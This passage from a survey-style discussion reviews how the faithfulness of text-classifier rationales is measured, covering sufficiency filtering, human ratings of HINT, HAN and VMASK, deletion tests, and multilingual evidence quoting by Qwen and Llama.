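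Metzner and colleagues then used sufficiency to filter out poor rationales before training. They define sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in probability, so higher scores are better. Dropping the 2,503 rationales that scored 0.2 or less raised the basic version's macro F1 from 57.1 to 58.6. A stricter cut-off removed 15,729 rationales, including most of those that had led to wrong predictions, but raised macro F1 only to 58.0. In the experiments with few rationales, filtering had no consistent effect.

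Sufficiency was also higher for common cancers than for rare ones. Metzner and colleagues think this is because the classifier is more confident about common cancers, and doubt that specialists mark them better. A low score may therefore mean that the classifier has not yet learned to recognise a rare cancer from a few words, and discarding the specialist's rationale could remove an example it needs to learn from.

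Kamp and colleagues raise a similar doubt in a different way. They use sufficiency in its usual sense, where a low score means that the probability stays high when the classifier sees only the rationale. They expected classifiers to be most accurate on texts with low scores, but when they compared the highest-scoring tenth of texts with the lowest-scoring tenth, classifiers were generally more accurate on the high-scoring texts. They conclude that sufficiency measures how the surrounding words affect the prediction, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

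The formula may explain some of this pattern. In their worked example, they subtract the correct label's probability given the rationale from its probability given the full text. If they did so throughout, then with two classes a score of 0.6 is possible only when the model gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, so its prediction is right, and a score of −0.6 only when that probability is at most 0.4, so its prediction is wrong.

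Kamp and colleagues also compared two ways of combining annotators' marks on HateXplain. Keeping every word that any annotator marked gave better sufficiency in all four models than keeping only the words that all annotators marked, and it mostly made the rationales more useful in training. They take this as a reason to keep disputed words. The training results support that conclusion, but the sufficiency scores are weaker evidence, because a longer rationale is closer to the full text and would tend to score better even if the added words were random.

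### Asking readers

Researchers can also ask people to judge explanations. Yan, Gui and He (2022) did this for HINT, the classifier they introduced in *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (its code is named SINE). HINT computes two vectors for each sentence, one meant to capture evidence for the label and the other the sentence's topic. It lets sentences on similar topics influence one another, then averages them to classify the document. Its display highlights words, colours each sentence by sentiment and groups sentences by topic. HINT classified 89.1 per cent of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 87.6 per cent for BERT.

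Three evaluators with at least a master's degree in computer science rated the explanations that HINT and two other self-interpretable classifiers, HAN and VMASK, produced for 100 texts. HAN weights words and sentences by attention, and VMASK learns to mask unimportant words. The table gives the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Quality rated | HAN | VMASK | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads readers to the right label | 3.89 | 4.13 | 4.37 |
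| Faithful to the prediction | 3.92 | 4.06 | 4.28 |
| Informative | 3.79 | 3.93 | 4.11 |

HINT's ratings are all about 0.2 points higher than VMASK's. The evaluators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.37 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). HINT's display also contains more information than the others, including a sentiment for every sentence, which makes the document's label easy to guess. The faithfulness ratings are weak evidence, because the evaluators could see whether an explanation fitted the prediction but not how the network had computed it.

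A deletion test by Yan and colleagues shows that the highlights that look most sensible to people may not be the words that most affect a classifier's accuracy. They removed the 60 words that each method ranked highest across the IMDB data. Removing VMASK's words, which were mostly opinions such as "recommend" and "poorly", lowered accuracy by 2.3 per cent. Removing HINT's words, which included "scripts", "mysteries" and "werewolf", lowered it by 4.6 per cent, although few annotators would mark "mysteries" as a reason to call a review positive or negative.

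Yan and colleagues compared HINT's and VMASK's highlights in beer reviews with sentences that people had marked. For appearance, precision was 84.4 per cent for HINT and 33.8 per cent for VMASK. They attribute VMASK's low scores to the fact that it selects single words, while HINT selects a whole sentence. Selecting single words could explain low recall but not low precision, since the generator of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola also chose words separately and reached 94.8 per cent precision on appearance.

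Counting people's correct answers is more informative than collecting their ratings, but the questions have to be about the model. Jain and colleagues asked people to judge a review's sentiment from the words FRESH selected, which tests whether the words reveal the label. A method that ignored the classifier and picked emotional words could do just as well. Pruthi and colleagues came closer to testing whether highlights help people catch a fault. They asked students to spot a classifier's reliance on gender, which the manipulated highlights hid completely. Readers could also use a highlight to predict how the classifier will label an edited text. A wrong prediction would show that the highlight was misleading, even if it had looked convincing.

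### Evidence quoted by language models

A language model can produce its own highlight when prompted to copy out the words that support its answer. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with two openly available models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each text, each model gave a label, copied evidence from the input word for word, and wrote a short explanation. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), checking claims (FEVER) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain).

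They translated the texts into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and asked for the explanation either in the same language or in English. Companies often want the English version because their staff read English. The evidence stayed in the input language in both conditions, so they could compare it directly.

They measured comprehensiveness as the share of texts whose label changed when they masked the evidence, and sufficiency as the share whose label stayed the same when they masked everything else. Higher scores are better for both. The table shows how three of Qwen's results changed when the explanation switched to English.

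| Task and input language | Comprehensiveness (%) | Sufficiency (%) | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Hindi | 71.9 → 46.1 | 25.3 → 38.7 | 0.417 → 0.467 |
| FEVER, Hindi | 57.9 → 10.1 | 33.4 → 61.2 | 0.197 → 0.243 |
| HateXplain, Bengali | 66.8 → 61.3 | 27.4 → 33.2 | 0.359 → 0.280 |

Comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and the fall in comprehensiveness was statistically significant in 19 of them. Agreement with people rose in 12 of the 16 combinations for e-SNLI and FEVER, but in only four of the eight for hate speech. Accuracy changed by at most one point. Rewording the prompt or asking for the explanation before the evidence made little difference.

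The evidence given with English explanations often scored higher on token F1, but Banerjee and colleagues conclude that it was worse, because the model was quoting words that summarised the case well without driving its decision. They read the rise in sufficiency as part of this problem, though on its own it would count as an improvement.

A model can use evidence that is sufficient for its label but not necessary. In the "superb film" review, for example, "wonderful" can support the same label if "superb" is removed. The results therefore show that the model's label depended less on the quoted words, but the model may still have used those words when it processed the full text.

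The amount of quoted text may also matter. In one Hindi example, a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining, and the task is to decide whether she used it because of the rain. With a Hindi explanation, Qwen quoted both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changed the label. With an English explanation, it quoted only the rain, and masking that left the label the same. Banerjee and colleagues present the English result as a case of high agreement and low comprehensiveness, but token F1 was lower with the English explanation (0.50) than with the Hindi one (0.67), and masking one phrase is less likely to change a label than masking two.

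In an Arabic example, agreement with the human rationale was low although the evidence was good. To support the claim that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, Qwen quoted only the words "its capital is Cairo", and masking them changed the label to "not enough info". Token F1 was 0.33 because the human rationale also included the statement that Egypt is in North Africa.

When Llama explained its label for a Chinese example of hate speech in Chinese, it quoted a slur and the insult that followed it. When it explained the label in English, it left out the slur and quoted only the more general hostility. Token F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.40, and masking the quoted evidence no longer changed the label. In Qwen's hate-speech results, agreement and comprehensiveness both fell in about half of the texts. Banerjee and colleagues recommend checking evidence in the language of the input and treating the English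 explanation as a summary for staff, not as a record of how the model decided.
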